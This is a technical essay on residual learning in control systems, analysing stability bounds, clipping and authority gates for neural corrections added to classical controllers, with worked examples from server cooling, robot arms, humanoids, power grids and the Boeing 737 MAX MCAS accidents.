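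An integral term makes the worst case worse, although it removes the effect of any constant correction. Suppose the network holds its correction at +10 points until the integral term has subtracted 10 points to cancel it, then switches to −10. The hall's cooling is then 20 points too low. If the integral term is slow, the temperature rises by nearly 0.8 degrees before the controller compensates.

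### What the base controller has to provide

The general form of this property is input-to-state stability: a bounded disturbance can push the system only a bounded distance from its target. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, defines it by an inequality that must hold from every starting point:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖r‖)

Here ‖r‖ is the largest size the input has reached so far. The first term is what remains of the initial error, which fades to zero with time. The function γ is zero when the input is zero and grows with the input's size. If the input is the learned correction, clipped at δ, the error eventually stays within about γ(δ), whatever the network outputs.

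For linear systems, γ is the immediate effect of a correction multiplied by the fraction of that effect that remains, summed over all later times. In the cooling loop, one point of correction changes the temperature by 0.02 degrees per minute, and the effect fades with a time constant of 2 minutes. The product is 0.04 degrees per point, or 0.4 degrees for ten points.

The inequality has to hold for the machine and its base controller together, before anyone adds a network. It is not enough that the base controller brings the machine back to its target when nothing disturbs it. One of Sontag's counterexamples is

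dx/dt = −arctan(x) + r

The pull back towards zero grows with the error but never exceeds π/2, about 1.57. A constant push of 1 moves the system to 1.56, and a push of 1.5 moves it to 14. A push of 1.6 exceeds the maximum pull, so the error grows without limit. Any base controller whose actuator has a maximum output also pulls back with limited force.

Another counterexample is a robot arm that can rotate and extend. Its controller resembles PID without the integral term, and the arm settles when its targets are constant. But some moving targets, all within fixed bounds, make it swing further and further out, an effect Sontag calls "nonlinear resonance". In the equations, the targets act as an added torque and an added force, as a learned correction would. A clipped network could therefore destabilize this arm in principle, although Sontag does not say how large the inputs have to be.

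The arm does have a weaker property, which is that limiting its accumulated input limits its error. For such a machine, a budget for the total correction over time would therefore guarantee a limit on the error, which a clip on the peak correction cannot do. But a network that corrects continuously will use up any fixed budget.

Small corrections are not automatically safe either. As Sontag, in *A Remark on the Converging-Input Converging-State Property*, points out, even an input that fades to zero can drive some otherwise stable systems to infinity. The paper also gives an example of a system without input-to-state stability that bears on limits set as a share of the base command:

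dx/dt = (−1 + u) x, with u between 0 and 1

If the base controller contributes −x and the correction contributes ux, then u is the share of the base command that the correction cancels. At u = 1, nothing pulls the system back, so it stays where it is. A machine that does not settle by itself therefore needs u to be well below 1.

The same paper also proves a more reassuring result, that any asymptotically stable system stays near its target if the initial error and the input are both small enough. But the theorem shows only that safe limits exist, without giving the input limit an engineer needs to set a clip.

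### A limit for a robot arm

Jihong Kim and colleagues derived such a number for a six-jointed arm in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (September 2026). Their classical base combines a model predictive controller, which plans the joint torques, with a disturbance observer, which estimates outside forces. The observer does this by comparing the torque that the arm's motion should have required with the torque the motors applied. It smooths its estimate to remove noise, so it misses most of the disturbances that change faster than about 1.8 times a second, and it also misses part of the friction. The network learns to supply the torque that the observer leaves uncorrected.

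Let |x| be the size of the tracking error, which combines the errors in six joint angles and six joint speeds. Let V be the cost of the best plan that the model predictive controller can find from that state. The derivation treats V as a kind of energy:

1. Without disturbances, V falls at every step by at least c|x|².
2. An uncorrected disturbance e adds at most γ|e| to V, so the change in V is at most −c|x|² + γ|e|. (Here γ is a constant.)
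3. The designer picks a radius r within which the error should settle. At |x| = r the two terms balance if |e| = cr²/γ, and the design reserves this amount for what the observer misses.
4. In the worst case, the network's correction a points in exactly the wrong direction, and the total disturbance is cr²/γ + |a|.
5. V still cannot rise outside the radius if γ times this total is at most c|x|². Solving for the correction gives

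|a| ≤ (c/γ) (|x|² − r²)

The limit is zero inside the radius. It no longer depends on the unknown disturbance, so software can compute it from the measured error alone, without optimisation. If the network's correction exceeds the limit, the software scales the whole correction down and keeps its direction.

Kim and colleagues estimated c = 9.65 and γ = 2.02 and chose r = 0.05. At an error of 0.1, which they consider representative while the arm is still settling, the limit comes to 4.78 × (0.01 − 0.0025), or about 0.04 newton-metres (N·m). The disturbances that the network has to correct reach the scale of whole newton-metres. Kim and colleagues concede that the exact limit would in effect never let the network act. They therefore multiplied it by 3.5 and capped it at 3 N·m:

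| Tracking error | Exact limit (N·m) | Limit in use (N·m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.79 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Between the first row and the last, the limit in use is looser than the proof allows, so a bad correction can make V rise. The error is then certain to settle only within a wider radius, which the paper gives as √(r² + γ × 3/c). With the constants above, this comes to about 0.79, sixteen times the original radius of 0.05, though the paper does not report this figure itself. If the whole error were in the angle of one joint, the radius would widen from 3 degrees to 45 degrees.

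Besides the network, the guarantee is also loose because the amount reserved in step 3 is only 0.012 N·m, roughly a hundredth of the disturbances that the observer misses. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a larger disturbance determines the radius, which is then √(γ|e|/c). At 1 N·m the radius is 0.46, even with the network switched off.

One test of the limit replaced the trained network with an adversary that always pushed as hard as it could in the same direction as the disturbance. Without the limit, the error grew far beyond that of the base controller alone, but with the limit it stayed within the theoretical bound. This adversary makes the worst choice for a single step, but one that timed its pushes to build up a swing might cause larger errors over many steps.

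Without the limit, the reward collapsed once during training and took tens of rounds to recover, and the final network corrected disturbances less accurately.

On a real arm carrying a 500-gram counterweight, with an added oscillating disturbance, the correction reduced the average tracking error on a circular path from 25.7 to 18.5 millimetres, or 27.8%, and on a figure-of-eight path by 16.7%. The team then shook the arm's base, which they had never done in training, and the correction reduced the error in the shape of the path by 38.0%, from 16.1 to 10.0 millimetres. At 2.5 cycles a second, the shaking was too fast for the observer but just within the range of frequencies in the training data. According to the paper, the shaking affected the joints in ways already covered by training, even though its source was new.

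Kim and colleagues describe the guarantee as conditional. Their assumptions hold only in a region away from poses where the arm loses a direction of movement. They assume this region exists, because computing it is intractable for such an arm. They took c and γ from simulation, after matching the simulated arm to the real one, using the 10th percentile of the samples for c and the 90th for γ. So in about a tenth of the sampled steps, V fell more slowly than step 1 requires, and in about a tenth it was more sensitive to disturbance than step 2 allows.

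### Oscillation inside the bound

A bound on the error leaves open what the system does within it. The cooling loop can show this if the network updates its correction only every 1.4 minutes and holds it in between. In that time the base controller halves any temperature error, and a correction of 5 points shifts the temperature by 0.1 degrees. Expressing the correction r as its effect in degrees, the temperature at the next update is

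x⁺ = 0.5x + r

Suppose the network has learned to react too strongly, with r = −2x, which is 100 points of cooling per degree. Without a clip, x⁺ = −1.5x, so the error changes sign and grows by half at each update.

If the correction is clipped at 0.1 degrees, or 5 points, an initial error of 0.01 degrees becomes −0.015, 0.023, −0.034 and then 0.051. The clip takes effect at 0.051, and the error soon alternates steadily between a and −a, where 0.5a − 0.1 = −a. This gives a = 0.1/1.5, or about 0.067 degrees, which is well inside the worst-case bound for this clip of 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 degrees.

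Clipping has turned runaway growth into a small, permanent oscillation. A tighter clip would shrink the oscillation but not stop it, because close to the setpoint the correction is too small for any clip to affect. A swing of 0.07 degrees would hardly affect the servers, but the cooling equipment might be affected, since the correction jumps between +5 and −5 points every 1.4 minutes while the network is on.

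### Limiting how strongly the network reacts

The oscillation comes from the slope of the correction, meaning how much it changes per degree of error, and a clip does not limit the slope. With r = −sx, the next error is (0.5 − s)x, which shrinks if s is between −0.5 and 1.5. The network can therefore remove up to 25 points of cooling per degree or add up to 75. The network in the example added 100. Such a range of slopes is called a sector. This limit on the slope matters only for measurements that the correction influences. A correction based only on outdoor temperature cannot cause this oscillation, because changing the cooling does not change the weather.

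The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, gives a simpler but stricter rule. A system's gain is the largest ratio of its output energy to its input energy. If the network's gain times the gain of the rest of the loop is below 1, a disturbance shrinks each time it goes round. In the example, the rest of the loop has a gain of 2, so the network's slope must stay below 0.5, or 25 points per degree, in either direction. The rule does not account for whether the network is pushing the right way, so it excludes two thirds of the safe range on the useful side.

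Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2020) enforced this rule on neural networks in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization*. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix, which can stretch a signal by at most a certain factor. With the usual activation functions, the product of these factors is an upper limit on the gain of the whole network, so rescaling the matrices can keep the gain within any chosen limit. Takase and colleagues warn that the resulting controller may perform poorly. The rule also requires the plant to have a finite gain, so it excludes plants such as an inverted pendulum. A base controller that balances the pendulum could solve this problem, because the network would then act on an already stable system. As an alternative to this rule, Takase and colleagues train the network first and then test it with a less strict condition, which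 proves stability only in a region around the target.

*Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Jin and Lavaei, 2018) sets separate lower and upper limits on the slope for each pair of measurement and command. This extends the sector idea to many signals at once, and it can allow steep slopes in one direction while ruling them out in the other. The guarantee holds even while the network is learning, provided the slopes stay within their limits. It assumes that the linear part of the system is already stable, which in residual learning the base controller would have to ensure. Jin and Lavaei tested the method on aircraft flying in formation and on frequency regulation in a power system.

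### Giving the network only surprises

*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead changes what the network receives. It adds an observer, a model that runs alongside the plant, receives the same commands and predicts the next measurement. The network receives only the difference between the predicted and actual measurements, called the surprise, and adds its correction to the base command as usual.

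Suppose the network in the cooling loop adds 5 points of cooling. The observer receives the total command, so it predicts the resulting drop in temperature. If its model is accurate, the measured drop matches the prediction, so the network does not react to the effects of its own corrections and the oscillation described above cannot start. If the network is also stable on its own, the whole loop is stable, however large the corrections.

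The idea goes back to work by Dante Youla and colleagues in the 1970s. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024), a survey by Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, describes how Youla's method represents every linear controller that can stabilise a given linear system, and how later work extended it to nonlinear systems and neural networks. Training can then search freely among the candidate controllers, because each one keeps the system stable.

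Barbara and colleagues compared this design with ordinary residual learning on a standard control problem in which the best controller is very close to instability. Both designs used the same base controller and trained on simulated runs of 100 seconds. Some of the ordinary residual controllers beat the base controller over those 100 seconds but became unstable in longer runs, so testing them only over the training period would not have revealed the problem. The controllers that reacted to surprises stayed stable throughout.

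Another experiment involved balancing a pole of uncertain mass on a cart. The observer's model is slightly wrong, so part of each correction's effect returns to the network as prediction error, and stability again requires a limit on the network's slope. The analysis allowed a slope of 1.7 for the network that used prediction errors, but only 0.15 for one that used the measurements directly, which performed far worse. The two limits apply to different signals, so their ratio is only a rough guide. A residual network without this kind of limit did well for most masses but became unstable with the lightest poles.

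The paper also tests a reward that conflicts with stability. The reward penalises only control effort, so sending no command would score best, but the system is unstable without control. A network that adds to a base controller could approach the best score by cancelling the base command. The surprise-based network cut the effort substantially and still kept the system stable.

*Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* (Furieri, 2026) requires less of the base controller, which only has to be a linear feedback that works near the target. Engineers usually have one. This weaker requirement gives only a local guarantee: the system returns to its target from within some region, but the theorem does not give the region's size. In a simulation, a cart had to carry an upright pendulum past two obstacles. Networks that were stable by design learned faster and did better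 than plain residual networks of the same size, about 7,300 adjustable numbers. The plain networks became unstable in one of five training runs and had sudden large losses in two others.

### Checking the network during training

Safety filters that act during operation can end up doing much of the controlling. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* mentions a stability shield that did this. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, by Cao, Borrelli and Joa, moves the safety check into training, so the trained network needs no filter.

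One approach starts with a certified base controller and a function V that falls at a known rate under that controller. With the learned correction added, V may fall more slowly, but it must fall at no less than a fixed fraction of the original rate. The correction can otherwise be any size within the actuator's range.

Each training step begins with the change to the network's weights that would most improve performance. The program simulates the changed controller and measures how close it comes to breaking the condition. It then searches combinations of recent changes for the safe change closest to the original one, using a cautious estimate of how quickly safety can decline as the weights change. If the result still fails the simulated tests, the program makes its estimate more cautious and tries again. The size of this search depends on the number of stored changes and safety tests,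 not on the size of the network.

As a test, Cao and colleagues trained the network to imitate a harmful expert. The task was to bring an object moving along a line to rest at a target, using limited force. The expert reacted aggressively and made random errors, and it failed from a large part of the starting positions and speeds that the base controller could handle. With training, the network's behaviour became more like the expert's but, by the team's estimate, it still succeeded wherever the base controller did.

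The proof requires the condition to hold in every state of the certified region, but the program checks only a finite set of simulated runs. It also estimates the smoothness constants from samples, because nobody can compute them exactly for a neural network. Cao and colleagues say the program's main limitation is that it is conservative, since it can only combine changes it has already tried.

### Why stability is not an explanation

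A guarantee reduces opacity in one respect, because an operator who knows the 0.4-degree bound can predict the hall's temperature quite well without understanding the network. A bound equivalent to 45 degrees in a robot's joint is too wide to help much with prediction.

A guarantee does not help explain why a controller gave a command. The calculation for the cooling loop used nothing about the network except its clip, so the bound is the same for a well-trained network, a random one and a malicious one. Kim and colleagues emphasise that their guarantee holds "for arbitrary policy outputs". This makes it valuable for safety, but a statement that is true of every possible network cannot explain what a particular one did. If the hall runs 0.3 degrees warm one afternoon, the engineer knows from the bound that the network could have caused it, but still has to find out whether it did.

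Furieri's theorem also works in reverse. Any controller of the type he considers that stabilises the system near its target, however opaque, can be written as a linear base plus a stable learned part. In the proof, the learned part subtracts the base command and adds the other controller's command. Guo and colleagues found the same cancellation in networks that learn from a human operator. A readable term in the formula, even with a proof of stability, is therefore no evidence that this term determines how the controller behaves.

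Kim and colleagues have a better argument for readability, which does not depend on their proof. They trained the network to output the torque that the observer had missed, so each correction has a unit and a physical meaning. Their design also summarises the last second of measurements in 16 numbers. When the team plotted these summaries, undisturbed operation formed its own group, and the weight of the load and the amount of friction varied smoothly across the plot. This pattern disappeared in a version trained without the disturbance labels. An engineer could use such a plot to see what kind of disturbance the network was responding to. It is harder to establish whether a given correction was right, because the true disturbance is available only in simulation.

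## Edge cases in which a small correction decides the outcome

The bound of 0.4 degrees for the server hall holds because the hall settles at some temperature whatever the cooling does, the cooling has spare capacity, and nothing sudden happens as the temperature rises. Other machines have less margin for error, and an equally small correction can determine whether they recover or fail.

### Losing the last chance to recover

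A pole balanced on its end falls faster the further it leans. The simplest equation for a machine of this kind is

dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1

where x is the distance from the target and u is the command. With the full command of −1, the machine can return from any positive x below 1. Beyond 1, it moves away faster than the actuator can pull it back. The states between −1 and 1 form the recoverable set, from which the available actuator range can still bring the system back.

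At x = 0.95, a sensible base controller gives the full command of −1. The rate of change is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so the machine slowly returns. If the network adds 0.1, a twentieth of the actuator's full range, the total command becomes −0.9. The rate is then 0.95 − 0.9 = +0.05, and the machine moves away.

With the wrong correction in place, the distance grows as x = 0.9 + 0.05eᵗ and reaches 1 after only about 0.7 units of time. Switching off the network saves the machine only if it happens before then. The actuator is already at its limit in this state, so the network can only do harm.

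An engineer who knows this can plan for it. If the correction can take away 0.1 of the command, the machine is safe only up to x = 0.9, and the base controller has to keep it within that limit. This shrinks the recoverable set by a tenth, whereas a correction of 0.5 would halve it.

The order in which the software adds and clips the commands also matters. Suppose the base controller is proportional and outputs −2x, which is −1.9 at x = 0.95. If the software clips this to −1 and then adds the mistaken correction of +0.1, the total is −0.9 and the machine cannot recover. If it adds first, it gets −1.8 and clips that to −1, so the correction has no effect. With this order, the machine recovers from anywhere below 1, because the base controller's excess demand offsets the mistake. A model predictive controller usually plans within the actuator's limits, so it has no excess demand and its designer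 has to reserve the margin explicitly.

### Crossing a trip level

Even in a stable system, a small correction can have a large effect if it pushes a quantity past a threshold. Grid engineers measure voltage "per unit", as a multiple of its nominal value. Suppose the voltage near a solar plant is 1.095, and protective equipment disconnects the plant if the voltage stays above 1.10 for two seconds. If each extra unit of reactive power raises the voltage by 0.1, a correction of 0.1 units raises it to 1.105, and the plant disconnects after two seconds. From a starting voltage of 1.05, the same correction would raise the voltage only to 1.06, and the plant would stay connected.

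The network changed the voltage by exactly 0.01, so the calculated bound on the voltage was correct. But the plant's output went from full power to zero, and a bound on the voltage does not limit how much the output changes.

The lost power then has to come from elsewhere. Suppose a town uses 100 MW, of which the solar plant supplies 30 MW and two lines supply 35 MW each. If each line can carry at most 45 MW, both are overloaded when the plant disconnects, because each must then carry 50 MW. If protection disconnects one of them, the other has to carry all 100 MW and will soon disconnect too. The learned part's share of the original command does not indicate how far the failure will spread.

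The two-second delay helps the defenders somewhat, because it lets brief mistakes pass and gives the base controller time to respond. A margin helps more. If the correction can move the voltage by 0.01, the base controller should aim to stay below 1.09. But efficient operation often lies close to a limit, so rewarding the network for efficiency can train it to use up the margin.

### Small movements that add up

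In the server hall, the correction sets a level of cooling, so a ten-point correction doesn't grow however long it lasts. On other machines, such as the robot arm that pushes a book onto a shelf, each command is a movement from the present position, so corrections of up to δ per movement can add up to nδ after n movements.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what this can lead to. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was ordinary hand-written software, so the case concerns limits on authority, not the opacity of neural networks. MCAS supplemented the pilots' commands by tilting the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high.

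KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport accident investigators, describes how the function's authority grew. Boeing first limited the function to moving the stabiliser 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 the company raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds and 0.65 degrees at high speeds. The stabiliser can pivot through about 17 degrees, so the maximum rose from 4% to 15% of its range.

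These figures applied to a single command. According to the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020), each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position. A pilot could move it back with a switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch also reset MCAS. If the sensor still reported a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

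On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigators at the NTSB, describes the sequence from the flight recorder. The first automatic movement lasted ten seconds, long enough to cover the full 2.5 degrees at the rate the FAA gives, 0.27 degrees a second. Later in the flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed with 189 people on board.

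Twenty full commands would add up to 50 degrees, about three times the stabiliser's whole range. Only the pilots' repeated countermeasures kept the total down. KNKT found that the force on the control column had reached 103 pounds by the end, above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for short efforts with both hands. In March 2019, a false sensor reading also activated MCAS on another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which then crashed with 157 people on board.

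During development, Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation. According to KNKT, they judged it no worse than a single activation because they assumed pilots would fully cancel each movement before the next. Under that assumption, limiting each command also limits the total. The accident showed that the assumption could fail when pilots had a heavy workload and several alarms triggered by the same faulty sensor.

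The revised software allows one activation for each episode of high angle of attack. It also compares the two sensors and ignores readings that differ by more than 5.5 degrees. According to the FAA, MCAS now stops at a stabiliser position that leaves the pilots enough movement of the elevator (the surface that the control column moves) to control the aircraft. Boeing based this limit on what the pilots can still counteract, just as the designer of the unstable machine above must reserve part of the command for the base controller. The total effect of a learned correction that works by small movements should likewise stay within what the base controller can undo.

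The accidents also show that the gate on a correction is only as reliable as the signal that opens it. Boeing intended MCAS for a rare condition, and a false reading made an ordinary climb look like that condition.

### Why the correction is largest where the base is worst

Sceptics point out that a network trained to correct the base controller's errors corrects most where that controller performs worst. This follows from the purpose of the design and would happen even if the training had no flaws.

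A small average correction can hide the hours when the correction matters most. Suppose a cooling controller is off by 1 point for 99% of the year and by 30 points for the remaining 1%, and a clip limits the network's correction to 10 points. The average correction is only about 1.1 points, but the network is at its limit for nearly 88 hours a year, when the hall is most likely to overheat.

In *Residual MPC*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured when a learned correction acts during walking. A model predictive controller plans a 25-kilogram humanoid robot's motion and the forces under its feet, and a neural network adds torques at the leg joints. The team compared the network's torques with the controller's, in size and direction, at each point in the walking cycle.

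The network's share rose just before a foot was due to touch the ground. Contact is difficult for the base controller because it assumes that the height of the ground and the time of touchdown are known. Around these moments, the network's torques almost directly opposed the base controller's, and they tended to oppose them during the rest of the cycle too. The base controller plans for heel and toe to land together, so an engineer who read only its plan would have expected flat-footed steps. With the correction, the robot landed on the heel and pushed off with the toe.

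The network also corrected more when the robot moved sideways while turning inwards, and this is easier to explain. The movement brings the knees close together, and the base controller has no rule against the legs colliding. With the base controller alone, the knees collided in a fast turn. The network avoided the collision by raising the body and changing the path of the swinging leg. The readable base controller helped here even though the network overrode it, because the engineers knew what it left out and could make a good guess at what the network was doing.

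Legged robots are an extreme case because they make contact with the ground at every step. But Kim and colleagues' correction for a robot arm also removed a larger share of the error when they shook the arm's base than when the base was still.

### A gate that gives more authority as performance falls

*Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, by Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, builds this pattern into the gate. The base is a neural network that learned to walk by reinforcement learning and then stays fixed, so the work bears on authority and not on readability. The correction keeps learning while the robot runs. Its overall authority γ follows the robot's performance J:

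γ = γ_min + k × (J_normal − J) / (J_normal − J_worst)

J_worst is the lowest performance since the trouble began, and k is a constant. The paper adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The correction has its minimum authority at normal performance and k more at the worst point, up to a cap. The gate also gives extra authority to any joint with a persistent error, and fixed bounds limit the result for each joint and for all joints together.

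The gate also shrinks the correction for a joint if it has the opposite sign to the base command. The reasoning is that the base policy still roughly stabilises the robot after a change, so a correction that opposes it is more likely to be a mistake.

In simulation, the team changed a four-legged robot's body or surroundings in the middle of a run. They counted the control steps until the robot had regained half of the reward it had lost, up to a maximum of 4,500:

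| Change | Base policy alone | With an ordinary learned correction | With the gated correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors weakened to 76% | Over 4,500 | 3,590 | 3,962 |
| Body 15% heavier | 1,950 | 1,834 | 168 |
| Friction 2.1 times as high | Over 4,500 | 2,290 | 189 |

With extra mass or friction, the gated correction recovered about ten times faster than the ordinary one. With weak motors, seven of the nine other methods recovered faster than the gated correction. Some of these faster recoveries mean little, because a method that loses more performance can regain half the loss quickly and still perform badly. One method that kept retraining the whole policy recovered faster but ended at about a quarter of normal performance, while the gated correction ended at two thirds. Another, PEARL, which had trained on many variants of the robot, recovered faster and earned about a third more reward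 over the whole run.

The team then added the parts of the gate one at a time in the high-friction test. Without any limit on the correction, the robot did not recover within the run. With a bound on the correction's size, recovery took 3,834 steps. The direction rule, which kept the correction from opposing the base policy, helped most, cutting this to 448. Letting the overall authority rise as performance fell only reduced it to 409, but giving struggling joints extra authority reduced it to 189. A designer worried about handing control to a network in a crisis could keep the direction rule and hold the authority constant, though recovery would be somewhat slower.

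The rule might have ruined the humanoid's correction, however, since that network was most active when it opposed the base controller. Jayasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that comparing signs depends on the choice of coordinates and assumes that the base policy remains stabilising. Whether opposition is a warning sign seems to depend on what is wrong with the base controller. If the controller is sound and the robot has become heavier, a correction should mostly reinforce the controller's action, but if the controller brings the foot down wrongly, a useful correction has to oppose that action.

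The gated correction did not extend the range of faults the robot could survive. With motors weakened mildly or close to the limit of what the base policy could handle, the robot stayed under control with or without the correction. Beyond that limit, it failed either way. When the team combined severe changes, the correction reduced crashes for weak motors with altered friction, although both versions came close to failure. In these tests, at least, the extra authority sped up recovery from moderate faults without worsening the outcome in the most severe cases.

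On a real robot arm, with ten trials per condition, the gate cut the average recovery time from 498 to 401 steps when the team scaled down the motor commands. When the motors ignored small commands, the gate cut the average only from 556 to 528 steps, a difference far smaller than the variation between trials.

The gate still has the weakness that MCAS exposed. It gives the correction more authority when measured performance is low, even if a sensor fault caused the low reading and the correction is learning from false data.

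### Fading the correction out in unfamiliar states

Defenders can answer that engineers can build the opposite kind of gate, one that turns off the learned part when conditions become unusual. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (Fabisch, Laux and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for a spacecraft that slows from 7,378 to about 150 metres a second during descent. The base is a PID controller whose gains change with speed and air pressure and are interpolated between settings for 21 points along the planned path. A supervisor would monitor the spacecraft's state and the network's output, and disengage the network as the spacecraft approached the edge of the conditions in which engineers had validated the network.

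Suppose the cooling loop's network was trained on outdoor temperatures up to 35 degrees, and a gradual gate reduces its authority linearly from full at 35 degrees to zero at 40. At 38 degrees, the network can move the command by only 4 points, and its worst possible effect on the hall's temperature falls from 0.4 to 0.16 degrees.

One measured temperature makes an easy test of familiarity. With dozens of measurements, the software needs a general measure. Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, try two. The first is the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the training data:

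uncertainty(s) = the smallest value of √( Σ (dᵢ − sᵢ)² ) over all recorded states d

where i runs over the measurements. The second trains several versions of a policy and checks how much their commands differ. Versions that learned from the same data tend to agree in familiar states and disagree elsewhere.

But Dodeja and colleagues use these measures for the opposite purpose. Their base learned from human demonstrations, and the correction at first acts only where the *base* is uncertain. This speeds up learning by directing the network's trial and error to the states where the base needs help. On simulated tasks such as lifting a block and fitting a nut onto a bolt, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives, including Yuan and colleagues' method of phasing in the correction at random. The threshold for uncertainty shrinks towards zero during training, so the finished correction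 acts everywhere and the method provides no protection after training.

A gate based on the base controller's uncertainty and one based on the network's both let the correction act in states where the base is weak but the network has trained well. They differ where the base is weak and the network is also poorly trained. There, a gate based on the base's uncertainty gives control to a network whose output is unreliable, while a gate based on the network's uncertainty leaves the weak base on its own when the machine may need a correction most. With the base acting alone, an engineer can at least work out in advance what the controller will do, which makes it easier to understand, though not necessarily safer.

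A PID controller has no training data, so it has no direct equivalent of base uncertainty. Model predictive controllers have a closer equivalent in the predicted cost of the best plan. Jeon and colleagues note that this cost jumps after a large push or when the model's parameters are wrong, and they suggest using it to decide how much influence each part should have.

Both uncertainty measures can also miss unfamiliar conditions. Distance depends on the units, so a change of one degree counts as much as a change of one kilowatt unless someone rescales them. Distance also covers only what the machine measures. A robot carrying an unexpected load may at first have familiar joint angles, and a cooling system with a blocked filter may show familiar temperatures. A sensor that is wrong by 20 degrees may also give values that occur in normal flight, which is why the revised MCAS compares two sensors.

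### Tests outside the training conditions

The most direct test of the second premise would compare the base controller, the learned policy and the combination in conditions new to all three, but few experiments include all of them.

Fabisch and colleagues come closest, in simulation. Reinforcement learning alone did slightly better than the PID controller under the planned conditions but did not generalise well enough beyond them. The team then randomly varied the simulated dynamics during training. The best resulting combined controllers tracked the angle of attack better than the PID controller did and were more robust to changes in the spacecraft's mass, mass distribution and flap speed. However, these changes lay within a range that the team had defined in advance and used for training, so the result supports training on a wide range of conditions but is weaker evidence about conditions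 that nobody foresaw.

Two studies of walking robots each leave out one of the three controllers. *A Modular Residual Learning Framework to Enhance Model-Based Approach for Robust Locomotion* (2025) compares a model-based controller with learned corrections against a policy that learned everything. Both followed speed commands well without a load. With loads outside the training range, the fully learned policy followed them much less accurately, while the combination held up better. Jeon and colleagues instead compared their humanoid's base controller with the combination, on unfamiliar ground and with unfamiliar gaits:

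| Study | Change | Base alone | Base with correction | Learned policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabisch and colleagues | Mass, its distribution, flap speed | Less robust than the combination | Most robust, within the trained range | Generalised poorly before varied training |
| *A Modular Residual Learning Framework* | Extra load | Not compared | Held up better | Lost much of its accuracy |
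| Jeon and colleagues | New gaits, uneven ground | Fell | Walked, but sometimes caught its feet | Not compared |

The humanoid's network had trained only on flat ground and with one pattern of steps. The team then tested gaits with both feet on the ground at once or both in the air. The base controller could not keep either gait stable alone, but it could with the network's correction. On rough ground, the base controller alone soon failed because it had the wrong ground height, while the robot kept walking with the correction. The opaque correction thus kept the robot upright in conditions outside its training, where the readable base controller failed. A gate that turned off the correction in every unfamiliar state would have made the robot fall.

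Jeon and colleagues compared all three controllers under familiar conditions. The combination could follow a range of forward speeds about 78% wider than the base controller could, and the fully learned policy did about as well. But the fully learned policy did so by vibrating the robot's ankles to glide across the floor, which probably exploited errors in the simulator. With the same rewards, the combination produced recognisable steps at the rhythm set by the base controller. So the base controller shaped the general behaviour, even though the network opposed many of its torques.

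With the combined controller, the robot's feet sometimes caught on the edges of pronounced steps. The engineers raised the foot-lift height in the base controller from 7.5 to 15 centimetres, and the robot then cleared the steps, although the network had never trained with that setting. The fix was readable and required no retraining, even though part of the controller was opaque. The rough-ground tests took place in simulation. On the real robot, the team tested only walking forwards, walking sideways and turning, to avoid breaking the hardware.

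## Working out which part of the controller caused an outcome

After a failure, engineers usually start with the log. A combined controller can record the base command and the learned correction separately, and the third premise in the case for readability is that engineers can tell from these records what went wrong. To do so, they have to work out which signal caused the outcome, and feedback makes this harder than it looks.

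### From one command to a whole run

For a single command, each part's contribution is known exactly. If the base controller adds 10 points of cooling and the network subtracts 4, the cooling runs 6 points above its normal level.

An engineer needs the log to show both the correction the network chose and the correction the machine received. A network that outputs −40 points before clipping has a different problem from one that outputs −10, even if the machine receives the same correction. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026), a proposal for training robots with a bounded correction, requires records of the correction the network chose, even when a limit changes the physical command.

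Limits and smoothing can also prevent the final command from being a plain sum of the base command and the correction. In *SwingRL*, the controller for hoisting loads, the correction is added before these operations, so the software also computes the command the base controller would have sent without it, starting from the same internal state. The software does this to give the network a useful input, but an engineer could subtract that command from the actual one to find the correction's effect at that step.

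These single-step effects can't simply be added up over a whole run, because the base controller responds to temperatures that earlier corrections helped to produce. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) state this formally in *RoboPSer*, for a robotic hand that spins pens. They write each sequence of commands as the base commands plus a scaled correction. They point out that the base commands in this sum belong to the corrected run, because earlier corrections change what the hand measures later. The base controller might never have produced that sequence on its own. Their base controller is a learned policy, but the argument holds for any base controller that uses feedback.

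The base controller can also influence the network's correction. The network in *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) receives the base command as an input, so an odd base command can lead to an odd correction. An engineer who finds a bad correction in such a system has to check whether the base controller caused it.

### Large commands that cancel out

In the cooling loop, if the learned part applies a steady correction of −10 points, a proportional base controller adds 8 points in response, and one with an integral term eventually adds the full 10. With the integral term, the log then contains two large opposing commands and a temperature exactly at the setpoint.

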